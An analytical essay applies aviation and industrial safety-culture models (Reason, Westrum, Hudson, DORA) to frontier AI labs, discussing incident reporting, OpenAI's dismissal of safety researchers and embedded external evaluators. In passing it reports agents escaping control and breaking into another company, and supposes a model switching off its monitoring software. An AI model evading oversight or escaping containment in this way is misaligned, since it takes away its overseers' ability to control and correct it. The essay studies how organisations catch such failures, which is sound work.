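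Much of this resembles the ASRS, but who reports is different. A pilot reports her own mistake, and the immunity protects her. A safe harbor that protected only the company wouldn't stop it from dismissing the engineer who admitted the fault, so a lab would also need to agree with its staff not to punish them for admitting mistakes.

Companies have their own reasons not to disclose incidents. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the attorney general's office said the company had admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that every major lab had identified the same challenge. No court has tested the allegations, but lawyers at another lab could already conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents.

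Confidentiality would also be harder to arrange than in aviation. NASA can conceal a pilot's identity because there are thousands of flights, but there are only a few frontier labs, and a detailed account of an agent's behavior would often reveal which one built it. People also need to know what to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, but notes that experts had not agreed on what an AI incident is.

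Labs have the advantage of being able to record what their agents do, so they needn't wait for agents to report their own mistakes. British Airways did something similar in the 1990s by scanning flight recorder data for events outside safe limits. If an event was serious enough, a representative of the pilots' union discussed it with the crew without identifying them to management. A lab could copy the scanning fairly easily, but it would have to find its own equivalent of the union representative.

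### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, traces the dismissals to a 1 September news article about Astra, OpenAI's latest model. According to the article, a new technique made Astra more powerful but left less of its reasoning visible. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read it for signs of misbehavior.

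OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs, and its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Greenblatt had also worked on contract for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He denies being the source of any leak to the press.

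OpenAI said it had dismissed the three safety researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. It added, in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that it would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company also alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose its specific reasons.

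The researchers responded with a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of the leak and say they believe they stayed within their job mandates. Korbak, who was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, says the company told him he had used unsanctioned channels. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and checked with his managers.

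Wang's case is the easiest to put through Reason's tree. She had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting, and says she asked the company to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the IT department didn't. Her inbox and the executive's were mixed together, and she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. If this is accurate, she made and reported a slip that many people would have made in her place, which is a blameless error on the tree. But Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed the email repeatedly. If she did so knowingly, the third question applies, and the answer could be a reckless violation. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself, so its objection is unclear.

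For Korbak and Balesni, the third question also matters most. OpenAI says its policies were clear and it had not approved Signal, although this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The letter describes the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and says the company was developing its policies in real time. Korbak also calls disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, in effect claiming that he would pass the substitution test. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the policies and the messages. A jury of peers might have been able to, but neither OpenAI's statement nor the letter mentions a jury or an appeal.

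Critics took the dismissals as a warning about letting AI companies police themselves. Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, point out that Altman had recently called giving independent evaluators the same access as employees "a great idea". OpenAI then reportedly dismissed people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators. These are consistent if the company meant access through channels it had agreed to, but the critics object to the company deciding which channels those are.

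Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerated dissent. According to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, Korbak posted on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. He lost his job less than three weeks later, so his colleagues may now read that post differently.

The dismissals could discourage reporting even if they were justified. Reason quotes two designers of aviation reporting schemes who warned that disciplining a single person for a report could stop useful reports from coming in. Korbak says colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns, though nobody has published figures that would show a change. He also says OpenAI's head of safety was in the meeting where Korbak learned that the company no longer trusted him.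 The ASRS, by contrast, separates the people who receive reports from the people who punish.

### When someone discloses information on purpose

Reason designed his decision tree for errors, and it works badly for deliberate disclosure. Suppose a tester believes that managers are ignoring a danger and sends her results to a regulator. She intended to send them and intended the regulator to read them, so the first question puts her in the same category as a saboteur. An investigator could reply that sabotage requires an intention to do harm, but then the verdict depends on whether the disclosure was harmful, which is probably what she and the company disagree about.

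The substitution test doesn't clear her of blame. If most of her colleagues would have been too frightened to contact the regulator, she fails the test because she was braver than they were.

Just culture can cover disclosure to outsiders whom the organization has approved in advance. Pilots, for example, can write to NASA without betraying their airlines because everyone knows the terms. Anthropic similarly tells employees to share information with METR, except in certain categories that it considers especially likely to leak, such as model architectures (the internal designs of its models). Staff can therefore tell beforehand that they may describe how an agent misbehaved but not the model's architecture.

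OpenAI has had this kind of dispute before. It dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak, and he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The October 2026 letter asks the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups.

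A clear line could still be in the wrong place. The worry about Astra was that its design might hide its reasoning, so a rule against discussing architectures could keep outside evaluators from learning about the hazard. But secrecy can also make AI safer. If a powerful design is hard to monitor, leaking it may help rivals build the same thing, and the dismissed researchers say the press article undermined their own work on limiting such designs. An investigator judging a disclosure would want to know who received the information, what they could do with it, and whether the person who disclosed it had first tried to raise the problem internally, but the decision tree doesn't include these questions.

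### Flexibility and learning at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation is also some evidence about flexibility. If Korbak's account is right, OpenAI let him improvise during an emergency and then judged him by its normal rules. On a carrier, the crew know when authority has shifted and what they may do until it shifts back. They also share the assumptions Weick thought necessary. At OpenAI, Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. People who disagree about something so basic are likely to improvise in different ways.

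OpenAI has tightened its security and monitoring since its agents broke out, and it has begun sharing more information about cases in which its models behave badly, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. The company also tried embedding researchers from METR and another nonprofit, although METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share.

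These are actions, the stage at which Reason expected organizations to fail. But they came after agents had broken into another company, whereas he wanted near misses to prompt reform. To find out whether a lab learns from near misses, an investigator would have to compare the warnings staff gave before an incident with what managers did about each one. British Airways kept records that would have helped with this, labelling each incident by whether the company was still investigating, knew what to do but hadn't done it, or had acted and was checking the results.

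## What does Westrum's typology classify?

*A typology of organisational cultures* (Westrum, 2004) classifies organizations by how they process information, especially information suggesting that something is wrong. Reason asked what happens to a warning after someone reports it, and Ron Westrum thought the answer also reveals what kind of organization received the warning.

Westrum drew up the typology in 1988, after earlier work on how institutions respond to hidden events such as child abuse. Some radiologists realized early that children they X-rayed had been beaten. Westrum writes that they often did little about it because they had little influence outside the hospital. So people can have the right information and still not use it, more because of their position than their character.

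### Power, rules or mission

In Westrum's account, an organization's culture starts with its leaders' preoccupations. Staff infer these from what leaders reward, punish and publicly emphasize, and those who want to advance adopt them. Leaders preoccupied with their own power and glory create a pathological organization, those preoccupied with rules, positions and departmental turf create a bureaucratic one, and those preoccupied with the mission create a generative one.

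| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Low | Modest | High |
| People who bring bad news | Punished | Neglected | Trained to bring it |
| Responsibilities | Shirked | Narrow | Shared, along with the risks |
| Bridging between units | Discouraged | Tolerated | Encouraged |
| Failure leads to | Scapegoating | Justice | Inquiry |
| New ideas | Crushed | Treated as a problem | Put into practice |

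In a pathological organization, people use information against their rivals or keep it from them. Westrum's example is from 2003, when budget estimates by the chief actuary of Medicare, a US public health insurance program, disturbed the administration. The actuary's boss threatened to fire him if he didn't keep quiet about the estimates.

Bureaucratic organizations rely on standard channels, which often fail in an emergency. On 11 September 2001, New York police knew that the north tower of the World Trade Center was about to collapse, but they did not tell the firefighters inside, many of whom died. Westrum thinks that people in many generative organizations would have crossed departmental lines or found an informal channel to warn them.

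Westrum puts justice in the middle column, although Reason made a just culture one of the foundations of safety. Westrum seems to mean that an organization can decide fairly who was at fault without going on to find out what made the fault possible.

He also thought that people stop looking for problems they can't do anything about. Managers of the space shuttle Columbia believed they could not save it if it was damaged, so they made little effort to get photographs of it in flight and even obstructed colleagues who wanted them. By the same logic, testers at an AI lab who have never managed to delay a launch might gradually test less thoroughly.

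Westrum cautioned that good information flow helps an organization achieve its goals, whatever they are, and that safety may not come first among them. He still expected generative organizations to be safer on the whole, because the conditions that help information flow also favor cooperation.

### Six responses to an anomaly

Westrum also listed six ways to respond to an anomaly, meaning a possible sign of a hidden fault. Suppose a tester at an AI lab finds that a new model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. From worst to best, the responses might look like this:

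1. Suppression: a manager threatens the tester or gets rid of her.
2. Encapsulation: the manager moves her to a project where nobody will hear about the problem.
3. Public relations: the lab mentions the finding but plays it down as a rare quirk.
4. Local fix: engineers retrain this model and look no further.
5. Global fix: they check the lab's other models for the same behavior and correct it wherever they find it.
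6. Inquiry: they ask what in the training encouraged the behavior, and why earlier tests missed it.

Westrum associated suppression with pathological organizations, and global fixes and inquiry with generative ones. Bureaucracies, he thought, prefer encapsulation, public relations and local fixes.

One of Westrum's examples of inquiry is Sturdy Memorial Hospital in Massachusetts, where a urologist became suspicious after two of his patients turned out to have prostate cancer despite negative biopsies. The hospital rechecked 279 biopsies and found 20 errors. It then hired consultants to recheck about 6,000 more, informed the state authorities and wrote 88,000 letters to patients. It later reported that its workload and finances had not measurably suffered.

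The response to an airliner crash in Italy was very different. Because of heavy pressure from the French aviation industry, the accident report avoided assigning blame. Nobody issued a worldwide alert that one wing of this type of aircraft, the ATR-72, could suddenly dip in certain conditions. Westrum thought this might have led to a second crash, at Roselawn, Illinois.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a response closer to the hospital's. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, the company saw failures that its existing tests had not caught. It paused access to the model, built new tests based on the failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions. This response goes further than a local fix if OpenAI also uses the new tests on later models.

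But OpenAI chose to publish this case, and no company would announce that it had suppressed a warning. Outsiders mostly hear about suppression from people who have left or fallen out with their employer. Counting public examples of each response would therefore be a poor way to classify a lab.

The evidence that the types predict safety is also thin. Westrum found his most striking support in Amy Edmondson's study of eight hospital departments, which did not set out to test the typology. Staff reported many more errors where nursing supervisors encouraged openness, and the department with the most reports had about ten times as many as the one with the fewest. Westrum accepted that the open departments probably reported more of their errors rather than making more. The evidence is somewhat circular too, because he defined the types partly by how well information flows, and error reports are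 a form of information flow.

Death rates would be a more independent test. A 1986 study linked cooperation in intensive care to lower mortality, but a follow-up study did not support the link. Westrum wrote that "if culture makes a difference, it should not be so hard to detect."

### How Google turned the types into a survey

DORA, Google's research program on how teams build and run software, turned the generative column into six statements. Employees rate each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the average is the team's score. Reworded slightly, the statements are:

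- My team actively looks for information.
- Nobody punishes people for bringing news of failures or other bad news.
- My team shares responsibilities.
- My team encourages and rewards collaboration across different functions.
- My team treats failures mainly as chances to improve the system.
- My team welcomes new ideas.

According to an extract from their work published by IT Revolution, the researchers chose Westrum's model because they wanted to measure values, the middle level in a three-level scheme much like Schein's. Schein might have accepted that a questionnaire could do this, since he thought questionnaires mostly collect espoused values.

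DORA reports that a generative culture predicts better organizational performance and better software delivery, which is roughly how quickly and reliably a team gets changes to its users. McGill University's *DevOps and the Importance of Culture* reports that an early survey also found that team culture strongly predicted job satisfaction. DORA calls the six items "highly valid and reliable statistically", but its guide to the measure gives no sample size or effect size, so readers can't tell how much of the difference between teams culture explains.

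These outcomes do not include safety. The performance data also come from employees' own answers, and someone who likes their team may rate both its culture and its results highly. Fast delivery is an awkward measure of success for an AI lab, because a safety problem may be a reason to deliver late.

DORA's advice on new ideas has a similar problem. It encourages teams to experiment freely, which makes sense if the worst outcome is a broken web page that someone can restore in minutes. The high-reliability organizations that Reason admired would be more cautious. At an AI lab, a new idea may itself be dangerous. One example is the technique that reportedly hid some of Astra's reasoning. A team that adopted it quickly could get the top score for welcoming new ideas.

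### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times describes a group chat in which one Anthropic employee wrote, "It's what we've all been saying. It's just public-facing now."

Several colleagues supported him openly. The same day, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also spoke out, and some employees urged executives to pause development. Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Within days, Amodei published his essay calling for slower development, and Altman told employees that OpenAI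 was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

The pathological type fits this episode poorly, since employees criticized their companies under their own names and their chief executives partly agreed with them. It is harder to choose between the bureaucratic and generative types. If Anthropic's staff had "all been saying" what Coxon said, the message had been circulating for some time, yet he still felt he had to leave. That sounds like a bureaucratic organization, where messengers are neglected.

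But executives may have heard the message and disagreed with it. Amodei had already called publicly for regulation, so he knew about the danger, and Anthropic's stated view was that stopping alone could make the world less safe. Westrum's table doesn't distinguish between leaders who ignore a messenger and leaders who understand the message but overrule it. The two are easier to tell apart when someone can check the message, such as a report that a biopsy was misread. Coxon was making a judgment about the future on which well-informed people disagreed.

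The job market may also help explain why his colleagues can speak freely. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the best researchers are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritize safety to keep such people. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized, and employees say they helped move the company towards supporting regulation. OpenAI welcomes internal debate but says it ultimately bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology.

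In Westrum's account, leaders' preoccupations shape those of their staff. If the employees are right, staff at OpenAI also influence their leaders. Westrum noticed that in many hospitals, elite units and individuals could get away with almost anything. A lab might therefore tolerate a famous researcher's dissent because it needs her, without being especially open to bad news. An investigator could test this by looking at how the lab responds when a contractor or a junior tester brings the same message.

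OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers on 1 October is just as hard to classify, because the typology can't establish why the company dismissed them. If the company punished them for bringing bad news to people who needed it, its response was pathological. If they broke a clear rule on sensitive information, the response was closer to bureaucratic justice.

### Who may talk to OpenAI's assessors

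Westrum's "bridging" means contact between units of the same organization, but the idea can be stretched to cover outsiders invited in by a company. In September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, on rather different terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with access limited to agreed topics |
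| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks; OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff; no publishing of results about internal-only models |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run, but the scope is narrower than it proposed |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

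Apollo's terms deal most directly with messengers. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI chooses them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that assessors contacted by an employee who isn't on the approved list have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

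If a tester who isn't on the list thinks her managers are ignoring a dangerous result, she may well decide not to approach Apollo, because she knows OpenAI will hear about it. An employee on the list can talk more freely, but OpenAI chose her for it. The assessors also can't read Slack, the company's internal messaging system, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She says conversations with employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

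These limits matter most for evidence about culture. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argued for giving evaluators the same access as employees, partly because a model's danger often depends on how the company runs and monitors it, including how staff respond to worrying behavior. Testing a model reveals little about these practices, and the people who could describe them are the company's employees.

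Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes an OpenAI blog post saying the access should help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and can use a process to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. OpenAI says there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

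Critics object that OpenAI has kept too much control. The Mother Jones article *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on so much of what assessors examine. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, concedes that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, calls Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI is quietly walking back. Mowshowitz agrees that the terms fall short of the promise but is glad the assessments are happening at all.

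Lists of approved people and formal statements are typical of the bureaucratic type, which tolerates bridging. Anthropic's instructions to staff about METR instead make sharing the default. Still, some of OpenAI's terms make it harder to hide bad news. Transluce can tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused, and it will send its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

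### Can one type describe a whole lab?

OpenAI doesn't seem to fit a single type, because its responses to new ideas, bad news and outsiders seem to differ. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. Adopting new tools this fast looks generative. OpenAI's terms for outside assessors look bureaucratic, and its treatment of the dismissed researchers is in dispute.

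These differences may depend on how much people lose by acting on each piece of news. A new training method could improve results, so its inventor's colleagues will probably want to try it. A warning that the next model isn't safe to release may set the same people's work back by months. A lab can therefore welcome the new method and resist the warning without anyone deciding to suppress bad news.

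The lab's mission may also be ambiguous. Westrum wrote that people in generative organizations ask who needs a piece of information now. If the mission is to build the most capable model, the engineers training it need to know about a shortcut that makes it stronger. If the mission is to build such models safely, the people checking the model's safeguards also need to know, perhaps before anyone uses the shortcut. Staff who disagree about the mission will send the same news to different people, and each may think they are acting as a generative organization should.

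The documented time OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, and it rose faster after the Hugging Face breach. More safety work could produce more warnings, but the figure doesn't show what happens to a warning that threatens a launch date.

A single survey score could hide the problem. Suppose a team at a lab gives itself 7 for welcoming new ideas, 6 for each of four other statements, and 2 for not punishing people who bring bad news. Its average is 5.5 out of 7, well above the midpoint, although staff are afraid to report failures. DORA averages the answers because it treats all six as signs of one underlying culture. That is reasonable if the answers rise and fall together, but they would not in a lab that welcomes new ideas and resents warnings.

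The survey's wording is also a problem, because most of its statements are about "my team". Safety testers could truthfully report that their team welcomes bad news even if the executives who approve launches ignore it. Teams within a lab may differ a lot, and Westrum wondered whether an isolated generative unit would attract hostility from the rest of its organization. Researchers who later expanded his three types into a five-stage ladder had even more reason to check that an organization has a single position on it.

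An investigator with access to a lab's records could test this by following two pieces of news from the same month, such as a training method that improves a model's scores and a test result that could delay its release. She would record who heard about each, how soon, and what they changed as a result. If executives heard about the training method within a day but the test result only after three weeks, a single label for the lab would be misleading.

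## Does safety culture develop in stages?

Patrick Hudson, a psychologist at Leiden University who studied safety in the oil industry, turned Westrum's three types into a sequence of five stages, with Westrum's cooperation. He kept the pathological and generative types as the two ends, renamed the bureaucratic type "calculative", and added a reactive stage below it and a proactive stage above it. Unlike types, stages let an assessor tell managers what to work on next as well as describe the organization, which is probably a large part of the appeal of maturity ladders.

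### Hudson's five stages

Hudson summed up each stage in a line in *Safety Management and Safety Culture*. He gave fuller descriptions written for oil and gas companies in a talk in Siena in December 1999. The table paraphrases both.

| Stage | Attitude to safety | Safety department and procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological | Nobody cares as long as nobody catches us | The department has no status, and the company does the legal minimum |
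| Reactive | We do a lot every time we have an accident | The department collects statistics but doesn't follow them up |
| Calculative | We have systems to manage every hazard | There are many standard procedures but few checks on whether people use them |
| Proactive | We work on the problems we still find | Advisers promote improvements, and the workforce rewrites procedures |
| Generative | Safety is how we do business | A small department advises on strategy, and the workforce writes a few procedures |

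A calculative company can have an impressive safety record, but Hudson thought safety was still an add-on there. He preferred to reserve the term "safety culture" for companies past this stage.

The lowest and highest stages of safety culture can look alike. In Hudson's descriptions, workers have a lot of freedom at both, because managers of a pathological company don't care what they do and managers of a generative one trust them. Neither company needs a big safety department. When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, an outsider couldn't have told from the size of the safety department whether safety had lost its status or become part of everyone's job.

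Dianne Parker, Matthew Lawrie and Hudson (2006) developed the descriptions further in *A framework for understanding the development of organisational safety culture*. They asked 26 experienced oil and gas executives in interviews what aspects of a company would look like at each stage. Some aspects were concrete, such as audits, incident investigation, training and contractor management. Others were more abstract, such as who managers think causes accidents, how they balance safety against profit, and what they think procedures are for.

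This was a sensible way to get descriptions that people in the industry would recognize, but the executives were describing kinds of company. Nobody followed a company over the years to see whether it passed through the stages. The interviewees were also senior, and the National Academies' *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* notes that senior executives consistently see their organization's safety culture as stronger than middle managers and frontline staff do. Drillers and maintenance crews might have described the upper stages differently, or doubted that they had ever worked at a company that had reached them.

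### Fleming's model and the Bradley curve

Mark Fleming borrowed the form of his 2001 model for the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) from the Capability Maturity Model, which Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute began developing in 1986 to help software companies improve. A company at the lowest level of that model depends on individual effort and is sometimes chaotic. To move up, it first learns to repeat its successes on similar projects, then standardizes its methods, then measures them, and finally uses the measurements to keep improving.

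Fleming called his five levels emerging, managing, involving, cooperating and continually improving. The *Safety Culture ToolKit* from RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body, describes the lower levels. At the emerging level, safety means technical fixes and compliance with regulations, people see many accidents as unavoidable, and most frontline staff aren't interested in safety. At the managing level, senior managers get involved only when accidents increase, and they are likely to respond with punishment. This level is close to Hudson's reactive stage. Fleming's names for the higher levels put more emphasis on staff participation, whereas Hudson expected trust and information to increase as a company advanced.

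The Bradley curve, from the chemical company DuPont, has four stages. In the reactive stage, people think safety is mostly luck. In the dependent stage, they rely on supervisors and written rules. In the independent stage, they become personally committed to safety, and in the interdependent stage they also look out for each other. The curve shows the fall in injuries that DuPont expects as an organization moves through the stages.

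The last step, from independent to interdependent, would matter in an AI lab. An engineer at the independent stage would check her own sandbox carefully before testing an agent in it. At the interdependent stage, she would also speak up if a colleague's sandbox looked insecure.

Other researchers have changed the stages to suit their industry. A version for small construction firms runs from "starting blocks" to "sprinting", and one for food companies includes "amoral calculators" and "doubters". Familiar names may help staff recognize their own workplace. But if researchers can change the stages this freely, they probably didn't find them by watching organizations develop.

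### What researchers have tested

*Maturity Models and Safety Culture* (Goncalves Filho and Waterson, 2018) reviewed 41 publications from 2000 to early 2017. The main aim was to develop or adapt a model in 33 of them, to apply one in four, to test validity in two and to test reliability in two.

A stage model is reliable if, for example, two assessors who visit the same company place it at the same stage. It is valid if the stage reflects the company's safety culture rather than something else, such as how well its managers fill in forms. Eighteen of the publications (44 percent) reported no check of either. Eleven reported some check of reliability. Fourteen checked whether the model's contents seemed reasonable, for instance by asking employees or by comparing it with another measure of safety. Only one publication gave evidence of reliability and of all four kinds of validity the reviewers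 looked for.

Even a ladder that passed these tests might not predict accidents. Goncalves Filho and Waterson suggest that researchers compare companies' ratings with their later safety records. They also quote the safety researcher Andrew Hale, who wrote in 2006 that "we know little or nothing" about whether or how a company can climb the ladder. He wanted studies that followed companies for years.

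Hudson reported that Shell's rate of injuries that kept people off work was no better than the industry average before 1985, and that it fell after Shell adopted new safety principles. The industry's rate also fell as companies introduced systematic safety management. Hudson said the figures could suggest an effect of these systems but not prove one. He also reported that, at one company, a considerable part of the fall came from moving injured people to restricted work, so that they no longer counted as losing time. None of this shows that a company's injuries fall because it has reached a higher stage.

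A better argument for ladders is that they give people something specific to discuss. Suppose five engineers at an AI lab read the descriptions for contractor management, and two choose stage 4 while three choose stage 2. Perhaps they disagree because the first two have read the contract and the other three have worked with the contractor. Their manager learns more from hearing them explain their answers than from the stage they eventually agree on. The reviewers think practitioners may like ladders because the discussion can matter more to them than the result. The value of that discussion is a much weaker reason to publish the result or use it to compare companies.

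### Why an average of 3 can mislead

Many assessors want a single result. HSE sells a service in which its staff rate each factor of a company's safety culture, give an overall score and present the results on a ladder diagram. The simplest way to get an overall score is to average the ratings, though HSE may use a different formula.

Suppose an assessor uses Hudson's ladder and gives Lab A a 4 for incident investigation, a 2 for contractors and a 3 for audits. The average is 3, so the lab is rated "calculative". Lab B gets a 3 in all three areas and has the same average.

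Lab A hires an outside company to build the sandboxes for its agents. It is reactive about contractors, so it looks closely at their work only after something goes wrong. If the contractor leaves a sandbox connected to the internet and an agent escapes, Lab A's excellent investigators will explain how it happened, but they won't prevent it. They may not hear about the contractor's earlier near misses, because nobody asked the contractor to report them. Lab B's investigators are less thorough, but it has a system for checking contractors. A director who sees only that both labs scored 3 can't tell which one lacks such a system.

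The offshore industry has had to consider this problem because oil companies often hire other firms to drill for them. According to the National Academies' report on the industry, the culture on a rig may depend more on its workers and the contractors who own it than on the oil company. A 2 for contractors might then describe the culture where most of the dangerous work happens.

There is also a mathematical problem. The stages have an order, but nobody has measured the distances between them. Moving from reactive to calculative could be a huge change and moving from calculative to proactive a small one, or the reverse. Any increasing set of numbers preserves the order equally well, but the averages change:

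| Numbers for stages 1 to 5 | Average for Lab A | Average for Lab B | Which lab looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 | Neither |
| 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 | 4.3 | 5 | Lab B |
| 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | 3.7 | 3 | Lab A |

The labs have not changed between the rows. Their ranking depends entirely on spacing that the assessor made up.

The median doesn't require equal spacing, but Lab A's median is also 3, so it hides the same weakness. The lowest rating, 2, at least shows the director which area is weakest. Reporting all three ratings is better, because the lowest one leaves out what Lab A does well, and a 2 for contractors may be less serious than a 2 for audits.

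### Must the stages come in order?

Hudson argued that a company can't go straight from reactive to proactive, because a proactive culture includes systems typical of the calculative stage. He said only that this "appears logical". The argument is reasonable up to a point, because staff can hardly work on the problems their systems have missed if they have no systems.

But a new company may not have to start at the first stage. Hudson mentions that Shell found it easy to set up new ventures by first defining a safety management system and then running the rest of the business from it. Such a venture would have the systems of the calculative stage from its first day, without waiting years for accidents to prompt them. Founders of an AI lab could do the same.

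An established lab can also show signs of several stages at once. OpenAI's tighter security after the Hugging Face break-in looks reactive, its Preparedness Framework and launch reports look calculative, and its decision to pause a long-horizon model and build new tests looks proactive. An assessor who chose the middle stage, calculative, as a compromise would describe only one of these three kinds of conduct.

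Companies can also fall back to earlier stages. Hudson thought success was a common reason. When accidents decline, managers decide they have solved the problem and stop doing what helped. Failure can also set a company back, because managers may return to old methods that once seemed to work. If the person who championed the change leaves, a new chief executive can undo years of effort.

Hudson explained such relapses with a model borrowed from the treatment of addiction. People who start smoking again still know that it is bad for them. Managers of a company that has relapsed likewise still say they value safety, and they usually mean it, so the change may seem smaller to them than it is. In Schein's terms, the espoused values stay the same while practices get worse. A survey that asked managers how much they valued safety would probably miss the decline.

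Goncalves Filho and Waterson object to the idea that safety culture improves steadily. They argue that employees' beliefs about safety can strengthen, weaken or relapse over short periods as workloads, budgets and politics change. Hudson plainly knew that companies relapse, but a rating records only a company's level when the assessor visited and can't show whether it was improving or declining.

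### A young lab that doubles its staff

A 200-person AI lab might have few written procedures, and a researcher there who sees something worrying might simply walk over and tell the person in charge. An assessor might well call that lab's safety culture generative. Hudson thought small organizations were more likely to get past the calculative stage because they are more focused and flexible.

A year later the lab has doubled to 400 people, so at least half of them have been there for less than a year. The number of possible pairs of colleagues has risen from 19,900 to 79,800, and as a result many people who need to talk to each other have never met. Managers introduce incident forms, approval steps and a safety department. On Hudson's ladder, the lab seems to have fallen from stage 5 to stage 3.

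The lab's safety culture may have got worse, if researchers now fill in a form and assume that someone else will deal with the problem. But the forms could also be a sensible response to growth, since informal conversations would have missed more and more problems. And the lab may never have been generative. Perhaps it had few rules because nobody had thought much about hazards, and it had been too small, or its models too weak, for this to matter. Because the lowest and highest stages look so similar, the assessor would need to find out what happened the last time someone brought bad news, and whether managers knew what their staff were doing.

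The newcomers also make the lab harder to rate. Suppose the 200 veterans still behave as people do at stage 4, while the 200 newcomers act on safety only after an incident, as people do at stage 2. An average rating would put the lab at stage 3, but nobody there works that way. Training the newcomers would probably help more than adding another procedure.

### Ladders in AI audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent experts examine whole AI companies, including their safety culture, as well as individual models. The auditors would interview staff and see confidential material such as governance records and decisions about computing power. With this access, they could try to place a lab on a maturity ladder. Outsiders can learn far less from a lab's published safety framework, which mostly shows that the lab has the paperwork of a calculative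 organization.

The proposal has its own scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which grades the audit rather than the lab's culture. At the first level, which is the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, which isn't feasible yet, they could rule out significant deception. A lab could therefore get a very thorough audit and still have a reactive safety culture.

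Brundage and colleagues want audits to be rigorous, traceable and hard to game. Existing ladders make this difficult because researchers have seldom checked whether different assessors would agree, and because a lab that has read the descriptions of a proactive company knows what its staff should say. Auditors could still use the descriptions to plan their questions if they also looked for evidence behind the answers. When asking about contractors, for example, they might read the contractors' own incident reports and check what the lab did about each one.

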